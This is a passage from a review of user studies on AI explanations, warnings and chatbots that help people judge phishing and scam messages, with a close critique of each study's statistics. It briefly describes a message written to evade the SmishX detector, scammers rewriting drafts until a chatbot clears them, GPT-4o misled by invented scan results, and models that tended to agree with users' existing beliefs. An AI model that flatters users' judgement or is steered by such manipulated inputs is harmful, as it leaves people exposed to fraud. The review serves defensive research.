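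Cau and colleagues nevertheless recommend counterfactual explanations where false alarms do serious harm, because fewer people overrode the mistaken warning. But they scored overriding a mistaken warning as correct, so this result counts against counterfactual explanations. The difference was only eight clicks, and if the two styles worked equally well, one at least this large would still arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = .288). The experiment gives no good reason to choose either style for doubtful messages.

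Other studies by overlapping teams haven't settled whether explanations help with false alarms. *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain* (Buono, Desolda and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 people and found that explanations kept them from discarding genuine emails that carried a mistaken warning. Greco and colleagues, with 900 people, suggest that false alarms may need simpler warnings without explanations. Their suggestion is hard to follow literally, because a filter that could identify its false alarms wouldn't show them. A designer could still use a plain warning when the filter's confidence is low and add an explanation only when it is higher.

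If a model fails to explain a warning, a browser or email program could treat the failure as a hint to check the message again before warning the user. Cau and colleagues dropped Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro because they couldn't get either to explain a warning about the genuine Facebook email. *APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT models to detect and explain phishing, reports the same difficulty. The tool recognised a Facebook email as genuine, and the researchers had to force it to write a reason for the false alarm.

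But a model will also write a justification for a false alarm if it receives bad evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-4o invented scan results in which six security scanners marked each genuine link as malicious, it labelled nearly all of 2,000 genuine emails as phishing. Without scan results, it had classified 97.4% of emails correctly.

### What people say they would do

In some studies, people look at a picture of a warning and answer questions about it. For *Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks*, Desolda, Aneke and colleagues (2023) surveyed 150 people about warnings for suspicious websites, comparing manually written explanations with the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Most explanations were understandable, and the researchers saw "some potential" for keeping people away from dangerous sites, but they concluded that designers needed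 to do more to win people's interest and trust.

*APOLLO* compared its results with that survey. Twenty people looked at four emails, imagined clicking the link, and answered questions about a warning written by GPT-4 Turbo. For each of the three phishing emails, 76.2% took the warning to mean that they should not continue. In the earlier survey, 52.8% took the handwritten explanation that way, and another 42.7% thought they should continue with care. People also rated the AI texts easier to understand.

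*APOLLO* treats these answers as choices of the safest action. But the question was about what the warning was meant to get participants to do, and someone can understand that they are supposed to stop and still click. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the emails had been flagged as dangerous, and the two surveys explained different features to different people.

The false alarm did slightly worse than the other warnings. It got the lowest average rating for trust, and 61.9% of people thought it meant they should not continue. *APOLLO* suggests that a strained explanation may alert people to a mistaken warning. But the gap in how many thought they should not continue was three people in a group of about twenty, and the ratings of the four warnings didn't differ significantly. In the much larger experiment by Cau and colleagues, where people had to choose, most obeyed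 the false alarm.

### After the warning has gone

*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* tested whether explanations have a more lasting benefit, using PhishXplain, the browser tool that draws boxes around suspicious parts of a page. In the user study, 150 people saw screenshots of four phishing sites, half with PhishXplain's explanations and half with Google's generic warning. After each one, they had to write why they thought the site was phishing. They then judged eight new sites, four of them genuine, without any warnings.

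| Warnings seen beforehand | Phishing sites recognised | Genuine sites wrongly flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 87% | 26% | 1.77 |
| Generic | 60% | 35% | 0.66 |

The explanations helped people recognise phishing without making them suspicious of genuine sites too. People who had seen explanations did better on genuine sites, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also named more of the real signs of phishing on the phishing sites, an average of 7.8 against 5.5, and had to notice these themselves because the warnings were no longer shown.

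However, the study resembled a lesson followed by a test. The researchers chose new phishing sites with the same kinds of features that the explanations had just described, such as odd addresses and requests for too much information. People took the test immediately, and having to write down reasons made them study the warnings more closely than someone trying to reach their bank's website would. The benefit might be considerably smaller for an attack with unfamiliar features, or after a delay of a few weeks.

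The introduction to *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* also says that warnings with explanations increased people's immediate compliance. The study doesn't show this, because participants looked at screenshots and never had to decide whether to turn back or go on.

People who knew the least about security gained the most from explanations. On average, they judged 6.8 of the eight sites correctly after warnings with explanations, compared with 5.0 after generic ones. The most knowledgeable people did about equally well with either kind. Only 29 people were in the least knowledgeable group, so the size of their gain is uncertain. But it makes sense that explanations help most when they tell people something they don't already know.

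## Do AI verdicts with reasons help people judge messages correctly?

A warning can stop people from following a link without making them better at recognising phishing. To measure recognition, researchers ask people to classify messages with and without an AI's verdict and reasons. The gains in these experiments are often much larger than those from adding reasons to a warning. But the largest gains came from AI that was always or almost always right, and people can do well with such an AI just by copying its verdicts.

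### Ten text messages, judged twice

Wang and colleagues tested SmishX, their tool for explaining suspicious text messages, on 125 people in the United States, 50 of them aged 65 or over. Each person judged ten messages in random order, five phishing and five legitimate, on subjects such as deliveries, banking and government notices. After each judgment, a button appeared that opened SmishX's short explanation, which starts with a verdict. The explanation appeared gradually, as if being typed, so that people would pay attention to it. They then judged the message again.

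Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. The last two columns of the table give sensitivity and bias, calculated from the whole group's answers.

| | Phishing recognised | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 83.0% | 40.6% | 1.19 | −0.36 |
| After the explanation | 97.1% | 11.5% | 3.10 | −0.35 |

Sensitivity more than doubled while bias barely moved, so SmishX didn't simply make people warier or more trusting.

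SmishX's explanations mainly helped people recognise legitimate messages. Participants made about 360 mistakes in 1,250 judgements before the explanations and 90 afterwards, and about two thirds of the drop was in false alarms. The share of phishing messages they missed also fell, from 17% to 3%.

People outside the experiment may need more help catching phishing. These participants knew the survey was about phishing, which may have made them suspicious. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people judged 146 emails each without help and erred in the opposite direction, missing 25.3% of the phishing emails but wrongly flagging 11.2% of the legitimate ones.

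Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed threats and false alarms. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which describes an experiment on sorting suspicious emails with an AI agent, gives four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. On that scale, participants in the SmishX study would have gone from 78% of the possible points to 95%, a large gain, though a little smaller than the gain in accuracy.

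### Agreeing with the AI or understanding it

SmishX was right about all ten messages, so participants' final judgements were correct only when they agreed with it. They disagreed in 90 judgements (7.2%), so the 92.8% accuracy is the share of judgements in which they agreed with the AI. Someone who copied its verdicts without reading the messages would have scored 100%.

The d' of 3.10 also measures how well a person and SmishX do together. It would rise just as much if people only read the verdict as it would if they checked the reasons against the message. An experiment could distinguish the two by showing some people the verdict without the reasons, but this one didn't.

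A second button led to a detailed report with more of the analysis and a screenshot of the linked page. Of the 125 participants, 97 (77.6%) never opened it, although 85 wanted it to remain available. In 14 comments, participants complained that even the short explanation was too long. That explanation already gave reasons, so people who skipped the report weren't necessarily following the AI blindly.

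Some participants clearly weighed the reasons. One rejected SmishX's weak argument that the fake Instagram message was suspicious because it linked to Facebook, writing, "I think the AI incorrectly labeled the URL redirection as fraudulent." The objection was reasonable, but the message was phishing. Others kept their own view because a parcel message matched their circumstances, or because they distrusted every shortened link, even one SmishX had traced to a legitimate site.

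Wang and colleagues also found no sign that reading explanations taught people to spot phishing themselves. Before seeing SmishX's verdict, participants were right 71% of the time on the first five messages and 72% on the last five, even though they had read at least five explanations by then. Any such learning would have made the experiment's comparison harder to interpret. People in the PhishXplain study did get better at judging new sites, but they had also had to write down their reasons.

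Yet participants' average rating of their own ability to detect phishing rose from 3.38 to 3.64 out of 5. One said that reading the explanations "as a tutorial" had led to more confident choices. With so few messages, the study could have missed a small improvement in actual ability, but the rise in confidence is not evidence of one.

Trust was also higher at the end, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.50 at the start, but the first question was about AI in general and the second was about SmishX, so the ratings measure different things. As the procedure is described, participants didn't find out which answers were correct, so they had to judge SmishX by how convincing it sounded and how often it agreed with them. A tool that made convincing mistakes might have earned similar trust.

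Copying a reliable tool can be sensible. SmishX had followed links that the participants couldn't open, so it often had more information than they did. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, summarises a 2021 experiment in which 865 people judged websites using detectors of varying accuracy. People who relied more on the detector were better at avoiding phishing sites. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025) found that advice about the specific email helped more than generic advice, but that errors in that advice could make people less accurate. When Wang and colleagues gave a separate group one wrong verdict, most of those who had recognised the phishing message changed their minds.

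### Raw evidence without a verdict

If people only copy verdicts, evidence without a verdict should help them little. Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet tested something close to this in *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*. They recruited 207 people through a directory of nonprofit organisations in South Carolina and had them sort real phishing and legitimate emails from a large university.

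One group had no help. A second saw background data that the researchers' software had collected about each email, such as the age of a domain, where a link redirected, and whether anyone had reported the address for abuse. The third saw a language model's verdict and short explanation, based on this data, the email itself, and an analysis of the email's persuasion tactics, such as false urgency or posing as a manager.

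| Help | Participants | Phishing recognised | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0.02 |
| Background data | 70 | 73.7% | 20.3% | 1.47 |
| AI verdict and summary | 67 | 99.1% | 2.9% | 4.26 |

Overall accuracy was about 51%, 77% and 98%. Stavrakas and colleagues call the gain from the background data modest, but it makes up more than half of the total improvement. It is also better evidence of understanding than anything in the SmishX study, because this group had no AI verdict to copy and had to work out what the data meant. Some of the data may have come close to a verdict, though, such as a report that other people had flagged a link for abuse, which needs little interpretation.

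The AI added another 21 points. The researchers credit the way it combined the clues, which is plausible, since few people know how to interpret a list of redirects and registration dates. But the AI also gave people the answer, and they could hardly have reached 98% unless it was almost always right. A fourth group given the AI's summary without its verdict could have shown how much the summary contributed.

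The total gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary workplace. The unaided group did no better than chance, whereas the unaided participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* got 82.1% right. One likely reason is that the nonprofit workers were judging a university's mail and, unlike its employees, couldn't know which offices it had or what its routine notices looked like.

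The paper gives two values for the AI group's d', 2.48 in a table and about 4.3 in the text. Both are far above the other groups' scores. The group's overall rates, used here, support the higher value. The lower one may be an average of individual scores. The formula gives infinity for anyone who gets everything right, so researchers have to adjust those scores downwards.

People in the AI group were also the most confident, but they were less confident about the few emails they got wrong. That is a good sign, because a person who feels unsure may stop and check.

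### Scam conversations

Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tested two kinds of help with chat conversations. Of their 78 volunteers, 42 had AI help and 36 did not. Each test had four scam conversations, involving a fake authority, a job, an investment and a romance, and four genuine conversations that resembled them.

In the first test, participants saw a score for how likely the conversation was to be a scam and a prediction of what a scammer would write next. If the other person then writes something similar, the user has a reason to be suspicious. In a genuine conversation, the predicted reply, perhaps a demand for money, should look out of place. To test the idea without AI mistakes affecting the results, the researchers set the scores by hand, knowing the right answers, and based the predicted replies on what the scammers actually wrote next.

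People with this help judged 95.2% of the conversations correctly, compared with 89.6% for those without it. Nearly all the improvement on scams came from the job scam, which 95% of the group with help recognised, compared with 64% of the unaided group. The two groups differed in age and education, and adjusting for such differences reduced the gain on the job scam from 31 percentage points to 23. At least 94% of the unaided group recognised each of the other three scams, which left little room for improvement.

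The second test was closer to what a chatbot does. A ChatGPT model read each conversation and gave a verdict with written reasons. In one conversation, a recruiter offered a job as a data analyst at $80,000 a year and asked for $300 to apply. The model labeled it a scam. Its reasons were that the recruiter never named the company, that reputable employers don't charge applicants, and that the recruiter pressed the reader to act fast.

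These reasons were specific and easy to follow, but they didn't improve accuracy. People without the AI judged 95.1% of the conversations correctly and people with it 93.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error ranges from a gain of about four points to a loss of about seven.

These two tests don't show that scores work and reasons don't. They used different conversations, and the second had none as hard as the first test's job scam. When people already get 95% right, even an excellent explanation can't help them much. The first test also showed everyone in the AI group both the score and the predicted reply, so the score alone may have caused the improvement, since a score set by someone who knows the answer is effectively a perfect verdict.

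### Help that leaves the judgement to the user

Many email programs already offer simpler help, such as showing where a link leads or highlighting the sender's address. These tools draw attention to parts of an email but leave the user to interpret them. In *Lending a Hand*, Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues (2026) tested several of these tools with 453 people.

Participants sorted emails of varying difficulty in a realistic mock-up of an email program. *Towards an Empirical Study to Determine the Effectiveness of Support Systems* (Schiller, Adamsky and Benenson, 2023) had provided a fictional scenario and a preliminary study that graded the test emails by difficulty. The range of difficulty made the main study less likely to miss an effect because every email was too easy.

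None of the tools made a significant difference compared with having no tool. One that used tooltips, the small boxes that pop up beside an item, did slightly worse than the others. People still liked the tools and considered them helpful, which is another reason not to rely on users' ratings.

The contact list and hovering over links affected people's answers more than any of the tools did. Hovering shows a link's real address, so it probably helps directly. But people chose whether to hover, and those who did may have been more careful in general.

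The background data in the university study may have helped much more than these tools because it told people things they couldn't have seen in the email, such as a domain's age, while the tools mostly point to things already there. Participants in the university study also had much more room to improve, because the unaided group was guessing.

*PiMRef* (2025) presents a phishing detector whose explanations highlight who the sender claims to be and what the email asks the reader to do. In a small experiment, ten people saw emails with these explanations and ten saw the same emails without them. The group with explanations was significantly more accurate and about 13.5 seconds faster per email. So explanations don't have to slow people down, though the faster answers could also mean that people checked less.

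The test had a serious weakness besides its small size. All five phishing emails were invitations from supposed conferences or journals, and all five genuine ones were security notifications about an account. The researchers chose the notifications because their urgent tone resembles that of phishing. But anyone who noticed the pattern could have sorted all ten emails correctly by topic alone, and explanations that highlighted each email's request may have made the pattern easier to see.

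### Who gained most

If the AI is always right, someone who always follows it corrects all her mistakes, so the people who did worst alone tend to gain the most. This may explain why studies disagree about how expertise affects the benefit. In the PhishXplain study, people who knew the least about security benefited the most. In the SmishX study, people with technical experience benefited more, with about 2.8 times the odds of improving by more than 20 percentage points (p = .043). They had wrongly flagged more legitimate messages at the start, so they had more to correct. Only 29 participants had such experience, and the researchers tested four characteristics, so this result could be due to chance.

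Age made little difference with SmishX. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 94.2% among people aged 65 or over, and the published figures imply a rise from 71.3% to 91.9% among younger participants. This is encouraging because scammers often target older people. However, Wang and colleagues recruited everyone through a website for paid online studies, and they acknowledge that its users may be more comfortable with technology than most people. People who rarely go online might find the explanations harder to use, or question them less.

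Stavrakas and colleagues found no consistent differences between demographic groups. They used education as a rough stand-in for technical background, which may have hidden differences between people with equal schooling but different computer skills.

Tan and colleagues report that people under 25 did about 22 percentage points worse on the first test's job scam than those aged 25 to 44, after adjusting for other differences. According to the paper, young people with AI help did better than those without it, yet they were far less likely to call it helpful. Tan and colleagues suggest that overconfidence led them to credit their own judgement, and warn that the people most at risk may be the least receptive to help.

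The data can't support that warning. The paper's standard errors, which show how precise each estimate is, imply that the AI group contained only one person under 25. The results also imply that this person recognised the job scam and said the AI hadn't helped, which may have been true. Even young people's lower accuracy is uncertain, because it concerns a single conversation and isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold.

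## Does asking a chatbot work better than reading a warning?

A warning appears whether or not users are worried, while a chatbot can help only if they already suspect something, open the chatbot and decide what to show it. But they can ask it about whatever puzzles them, such as why the sender's address matters or what to do if they have already clicked. Two experiments have tested whether such conversations help people judge emails, and neither found a convincing gain in accuracy. However, both used models that are now very old, and neither compared the chatbot with a written warning.

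### What the user has to do first

Many people already ask chatbots whether a message is a scam. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from September 2025, reports about 15 million messages a month in ChatGPT for "scam checks". It also cites a survey in which 36% of US adults, but only 16% of older Americans, had used AI to help spot a scam. The older group was more worried about scams, so a tool that people have to ask may not reach many of those who most want help.

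Someone who asks a chatbot gets an answer based only on what she pastes in, which often leaves out the address behind a link. The answer may also change if she asks again. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected security questions that people had put to chatbots, such as "Is Temu the shopping app safe?", and put 270 of them to five models, ten times each. Three commercial models gave consistent answers to between 92% and 97% of the questions. But when asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use, makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said once that it guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption. A user who sees one answer in a private chat has no reason to suspect that another attempt would have produced a different one, and nobody else is there to correct a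 bad answer, as somebody might on a public forum.

### Four emails and a chat window

*The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger experiment, run online by a team mostly from the University of California San Diego. In it, 295 people in the United States judged four emails in a copy of Gmail, with five minutes for each. Of these, 155 worked alone. The other 140 had a small chat window in the corner of the page running GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The chatbot did nothing until they typed, but the instructions asked them to use it to classify the emails.

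The researchers picked two emails that the model had classified correctly beforehand and two that it had got wrong:

| Email | Model's verdict beforehand | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot | Agreed with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Netflix notice | Right | 96.4% | 96.5% | 82.1% |
| Spam offering remote work | Wrong | 95.5% | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Genuine Amazon email | Wrong | 28.2% | 19.4% | 86.4% |
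| Genuine email about a flooded bathroom | Right | 58.5% | 62.2% | 81.4% |

Overall accuracy was 70.8% with the chatbot and 72.5% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly range from a gain of three percentage points to a loss of seven.

The choice of emails gave the chatbot little opportunity to help. Almost everyone recognised the Netflix and remote work emails without it, and the model was wrong about the Amazon one. Only the bathroom email left much room for good advice to raise the score. People with the chatbot scored about four points higher on it, a difference that could also easily be due to chance (p = .541).

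The scoring was also lenient. Participants could tick several labels, including "spam", "not spam" and "potentially spam", and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. Someone who ticked both "spam" and "not spam" every time would have got a perfect score.

The researchers deliberately used old-fashioned spam, so the results may not apply to more convincing attacks. GPT-3.5 is also a poor guide to current chatbots. Kim and colleagues had three language models, one of them GPT-5.5, score GPT-5.5's answers using checklists. The answers were rated good, on average, for 98% of the questions, but only 30 questions were about social engineering, the kind of manipulation phishing relies on. Still, someone who asks about a suspicious email today will probably get much better advice than the people in this experiment did.

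### Did people just accept the answer?

Of the 140 people, 138 used the chatbot, and all of them asked it to classify every email. Morales Flores and colleagues interpret this as cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool. But these people had been told to use the chatbot for classification, so their requests don't show what they would have done by choice. Some had also reached their own view first. One, who had already noticed the odd spacing and the sender's address, thanked the chatbot for "helping me confirm it".

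For each email, including the two the chatbot got wrong, more than 80% of people agreed with its answer. One of those two was a genuine Amazon email that looked suspicious because it asked the customer to reply with the type of card and its last two digits. About 72% of people without a chatbot also misjudged it, so most of those who agreed with the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot may have misled a few others, since accuracy was nine points lower among people who used it, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .071).

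The high agreement with the chatbot on the remote work email is weak evidence that people accepted a wrong verdict. Nearly 89% of people agreed with the chatbot, yet almost 97% correctly identified the email as spam. The chatbot probably flagged the email often during the experiment, even though it hadn't in the researchers' earlier test. Otherwise, most people would have both agreed with the chatbot and contradicted it. One participant also came away more wary of job offers that seem "too good to be true", which suggests the chatbot had warned them about this one. The lenient scoring may also have contributed to the result.

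### Fewer mentions of the sender and the link

The chatbot had a clearer effect on the reasons people gave. After each email, participants explained their choice in their own words, and the researchers sorted these explanations by the clues they mentioned. For the fake Netflix email, the two groups' answers were very different:

| Clue mentioned | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | 90% | 45% |
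| Link | 76% | 32% |
| Content, such as an urgent tone | 20% | 63% |
| Request for personal information | 12% | 39% |

If people with the chatbot really did pay less attention to the sender and the link, that is a bad sign, because a mismatched link is much stronger evidence of a threat than urgent wording.

But people may have looked just as carefully and reported it differently. They wrote their reasons after talking to the chatbot, so they may have repeated its points rather than their own. If they pasted in only the text of the email, the chatbot couldn't have said much about where the link led. At least one participant did look first, noticing the sender's address before asking the chatbot. Accuracy can't settle the question either, because about 96% of both groups got this email right. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask for a judgement and reasons before the chat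 began, or record whether people hovered over the link.

Morales Flores and colleagues report no significant difference in reasons for the other three emails, but their published percentages show one for one of them, the remote work email. In the chatbot group, 5% of people mentioned the sender, compared with 19% of those without it, and 17% mentioned a request for personal information, compared with 3%. Gaps this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. This weakens one of the paper's arguments for offloading, that the two groups' reasons were so similar that the chatbot probably hadn't taught anyone anything.

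People with the chatbot nevertheless reported learning something new more often, for 37% of emails compared with 19% in the other group. They reported it most often for the Amazon and remote work emails, the two the model had misjudged beforehand. Some of the lessons were wrong. After the Netflix email, one person concluded that any company she deals with "will always address me by my first name", which would lead her to trust any scammer who knew her name.

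### How certain the assistant sounds

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 people. Of these, 24 looked for intrusions in network traffic. The other 34 judged whether emails were phishing, a task much closer to what ordinary users face, although 22 of them had PhDs. Each of the 34 judged three emails alone and three with help from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Half the emails were phishing.

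The paper gives precision, the share of flagged emails that really were phishing, and recall, the share of phishing emails that people caught. These counts, worked out from those scores, match them exactly:

| | Phishing recognised | Genuine emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 93 of 102 (91%) | 35 of 102 (34%) |
| With the assistant | 49 of 52 (94%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

Tariq and colleagues call the gains "modest but reliable" and emphasise the drop in false alarms. But with so few emails, differences of three or four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The counts for working alone also cover all six emails per person, so they probably include the first answers people gave before consulting the assistant.

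The conversations were more varied than those in the larger experiment. Participants asked for a verdict in about half of their questions, and about part of the email, such as a link, in 39%. One participant used the assistant as a "sounding board", asking for evidence for and against the email being an attack. Another said, "At first I didn't know what to ask". A third wanted the assistant to ask questions too, which might help a user who doesn't realise that the sender's address matters.

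How people ask can also influence the answer. In pilot tests, the models tended to agree with what participants already believed, so the researchers instructed the assistant to form its own view. An ordinary chatbot may not push back enough when a user says a message looks fine, even if the message is a threat.

People were more likely to follow the assistant when it gave a definite answer, such as "This is a phishing email", than when it was more tentative. About half its answers were definite, and the odds of someone following those were about 4.8 times as high (based on the published coefficient of 1.57, p = .026). Participants replaced a wrong answer with the assistant's correct one 14 times, and replaced a correct answer with its wrong one three times. In eight other cases they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, which Tariq and colleagues attribute partly to the assistant's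 cautious tone.

However, the researchers didn't vary the tone at random. The assistant may have sounded most certain about the most obvious emails, where people would have agreed with it anyway. To measure the effect of certainty alone, researchers would have to give the same advice about the same email in both definite and tentative wording.

### Learning or practice?

Tariq and colleagues also report that people did better working alone after using the assistant, and suggest that chatbots could help build lasting skill. The researchers randomly assigned people to start either alone or with the assistant, which is a sensible way to keep practice from distorting the comparison, but this design can't show that the assistant taught people anything.

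Scores rose over the six emails both in the group that used the assistant first and in the group that started alone. People who used the assistant first had already judged three emails by the time they worked alone, so they may have improved through practice rather than because of the assistant. The later emails could also have been easier. A third group that judged all six emails without help would have shown how much people improve anyway.

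In the PhishXplain study, people judged new websites after seeing either explained or generic warnings. Both groups had the same practice, so the study is better evidence of learning than Tariq and colleagues' study, in which only 15% of the people who judged emails said they had learned something significant. A session of six emails is also too short to show whether months of use would improve or weaken people's skill.

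### Chatting compared with reading

To test whether the conversation itself helps, researchers have to give some people the same kind of information to read without a chatbot. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) made this comparison with 306 people, but the task was judging loan applications. Each person judged ten, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

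Some people saw only the verdict. Others could browse explanations on a dashboard, choose from fixed questions in a chat, or put their own questions to a language model:

| Help | Accuracy | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with fixed questions | 67% | 23% | 52 minutes |
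| Chat with a language model | 63% | 11% | 62 minutes |

A fifth group, which used a variation of the fixed-question chat, had similar results. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = .059). But people who chatted with the language model were significantly more likely than those with the dashboard to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They also understood less about which parts of an application affected the AI's advice. He and colleagues suggest that a fluent conversation can make people feel they understand the AI better than they do.

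This is a reason for caution about chatbots that check for scams. But the loan applications already contained all the available information, so talking about them could only help people interpret it. A conversation about a suspicious message can also produce new evidence if the chatbot looks up the link or reminds the user to check her account.

### The scam checkers people can use now

Some chatbots can now look up this sort of evidence. Claude users can add connectors, which let the chatbot use another company's software. The security companies Malwarebytes and Norton offer connectors that check for scams, and Norton also offers its checker in ChatGPT.

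In *Product showcase* (Pogorelec, 2026), a journalist tested the Malwarebytes connector with Claude on a text message about an unpaid speeding fine that claimed to come from Croatia's interior ministry. Malwarebytes' database returned "Unknown" for the phone number, but Claude still flagged the message as a likely scam because the number had a Philippine country code and the text pressed the reader to act. The connector also had no verdict on two links in IKEA delivery messages, but it gave useful evidence by showing that one redirected towards an IKEA order page. The journalist could then check the order in IKEA's app without opening the link.

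In a second *Product showcase* (2026), Pogorelec tested Norton's connector, which gives a verdict, a level of confidence, reasons and advice. It identified the speeding fine as a scam and correctly called a Black Friday email safe, both with high confidence. But it judged the email safe because it used ordinary marketing language, wasn't urgent and didn't ask for sensitive information, all of which a careful scammer could copy. It sensibly advised going to the company's own website instead of clicking the buttons in the email. The connector also suggests follow-up questions, which could help people who don't know what to ask.

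These were one journalist's trials with a handful of messages. No published experiment seems to have tested whether either connector helps ordinary users make better decisions, and according to the directory page for Anthropic's *Malwarebytes* connector, Anthropic cannot verify that connectors "will work as intended". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and that it has helped people recognise every scam operation the report covers. But we can't tell from these successes how often ChatGPT wrongly reassured someone or recommended a scam site itself.

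Newer research systems have also had little user testing. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes two user studies, but only participants in the second could use the system. They tried it and gave feedback, but the researchers call this study exploratory and "not a controlled evaluation".

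## What do people do when the AI's explanation is wrong?

SmishX was right about every message in the main experiment, so Wang and colleagues ran a second one to see how people respond when it is wrong. They showed a separate group of 50 people the same ten text messages, plus a fake cryptocurrency message they had written to get past SmishX. The fake message offered a shortened link to "see your demos". At first, 24 people recognised it as phishing. After reading SmishX's explanation that it was legitimate, 18 of the 24 changed their minds.

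These participants weren't unusually careless. On the ten messages SmishX got right, their accuracy rose from 70.6% to 94.0%, a gain similar to the one in the main experiment. Of the 50 participants, 22 had technical experience in computer science.

Of the six who stuck to their answer, two pointed to odd wording, two distrusted the shortened link, one didn't know the service and one gave no reason. In the main experiment, people had also rejected genuine messages because of a shortened link or an unfamiliar service. So the six may have been harder to persuade rather than better at spotting SmishX's mistake.

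People gave up a correct suspicion about as readily as a mistaken one. In the main experiment, participants initially called a legitimate message phishing 254 times, and SmishX's explanation changed their minds at least 182 of those times (72%). When SmishX wrongly called a phishing message legitimate, 75% of the 24 people who had suspected it changed their minds. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes from a single message and so few people that its margin of error runs from about 55% to 88%.

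As in the main experiment, nobody saw the verdict without the reasons, and participants couldn't investigate for themselves because the researchers had disabled the links and hidden part of each address for safety. Participants could only weigh SmishX's output against their own suspicion.

Believing SmishX could be a sensible choice. Suppose a tool clears 98% of legitimate messages and wrongly clears 2% of phishing messages. A user thinks a message is as likely to be phishing as not, and the tool calls it legitimate. The chance that it is phishing is now

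0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98) = 2%

and she has good reason to relax. But suppose every scammer tests his message on the tool and sends it only once it passes. The tool then clears all the phishing she receives as well as nearly all the legitimate messages, and the chance stays at about 50%. The same verdict is strong evidence about ordinary messages and almost worthless against someone who has prepared for it.

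### How many threats can an aid miss and still help?

An aid that sometimes misleads people can still protect them overall if it is right often enough. Let g be the gain in the share of threats people recognise when the AI catches them, and l the loss when the AI misses them. If the AI misses a share m of all threats, the overall change is

(1 − m)g − ml

This is positive as long as

m < g / (g + l)

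The two SmishX experiments give rough values for g and l. When SmishX was right, the share of phishing messages people recognised rose from 83.0% to 97.1%, so g is 0.14. When it was wrong, the share fell from 48% (24 of 50) to 12% (6 of 50), so l is 0.36. This value of l assumes that the 26 people who had thought the message was legitimate still thought so after SmishX also labelled it legitimate. The break-even point is then 0.14 / 0.50, or 28%.

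The table shows what this would mean for 100 phishing messages:

| Share the AI misses | Extra threats recognised | Threats no longer recognised | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.7 | 0.7 | +13.0 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 3.6 | +9.0 |
| 28% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 45% | 7.7 | 16.2 | −8.5 |

Good models miss well under 28% of ordinary scams. In Xu and colleagues' test of rental conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 4%. GPT-4o missed 45%, which would put it well within the harmful range, but the values of g and l come from text messages and may not apply to long conversations.

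The break-even point of 28% could plausibly lie between 22% and 37%, because the estimate of l comes from only 50 people. It also depends on how suspicious people were to begin with. Fewer than half recognised the handmade message unaided, compared with 83% for the phishing in the main experiment. If 83% had recognised the handmade message and three quarters of them had then changed their minds, the loss would have been 0.62 and the break-even point 18%.

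The survey could instead understate how much AI explanations help in everyday use, because participants knew it was about phishing. Someone who isn't already on guard has more to gain from a correct warning. She also has less to lose from a false reassurance, because she wasn't suspicious to begin with.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation, since they can raise the miss rate. A scammer can paste a draft into the same chatbot his victims use and rewrite it until it passes. If an AI missed 4% of ordinary threats, and scammers had prepared a quarter of all threats this way, its overall miss rate would be 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.04), or 28%. An AI could therefore score very well on old messages and still not help users.

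The formula also leaves out legitimate messages, where SmishX helped most. An aid could therefore raise people's overall accuracy while causing them to miss more phishing, which might leave someone whose savings are at risk worse off.

### Advice about the email, with mistakes in it

A single message written to defeat the AI is an extreme case. In ordinary use, occasional mistakes are mixed in with good advice, and *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* tested something closer to this. The study had 489 people judge emails with and without guidance, and compared three kinds of guidance. Generic advice gave basic tips that are common online. "Perfect" advice gave accurate tips about the particular email. According to *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), a short summary of the study, "realistic" advice was similar to "perfect" advice but included occasional errors of the kind an AI system might make.

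The tips come from features that software extracts from the email, so they can be wrong or misleading if the software misinterprets those features. *PhishED* (Jenkins, Kokciyan and Vaniea, 2022) describes an earlier tool from members of the same team. If an email mentions PayPal but its links don't lead to PayPal's official site, the tool can tell the user so. That would expose a fake PayPal notice. But a small shop's genuine receipt might also mention PayPal, because the customer paid that way, and link only to the shop. The tip would then be true but still push the customer towards thinking the receipt was fake.

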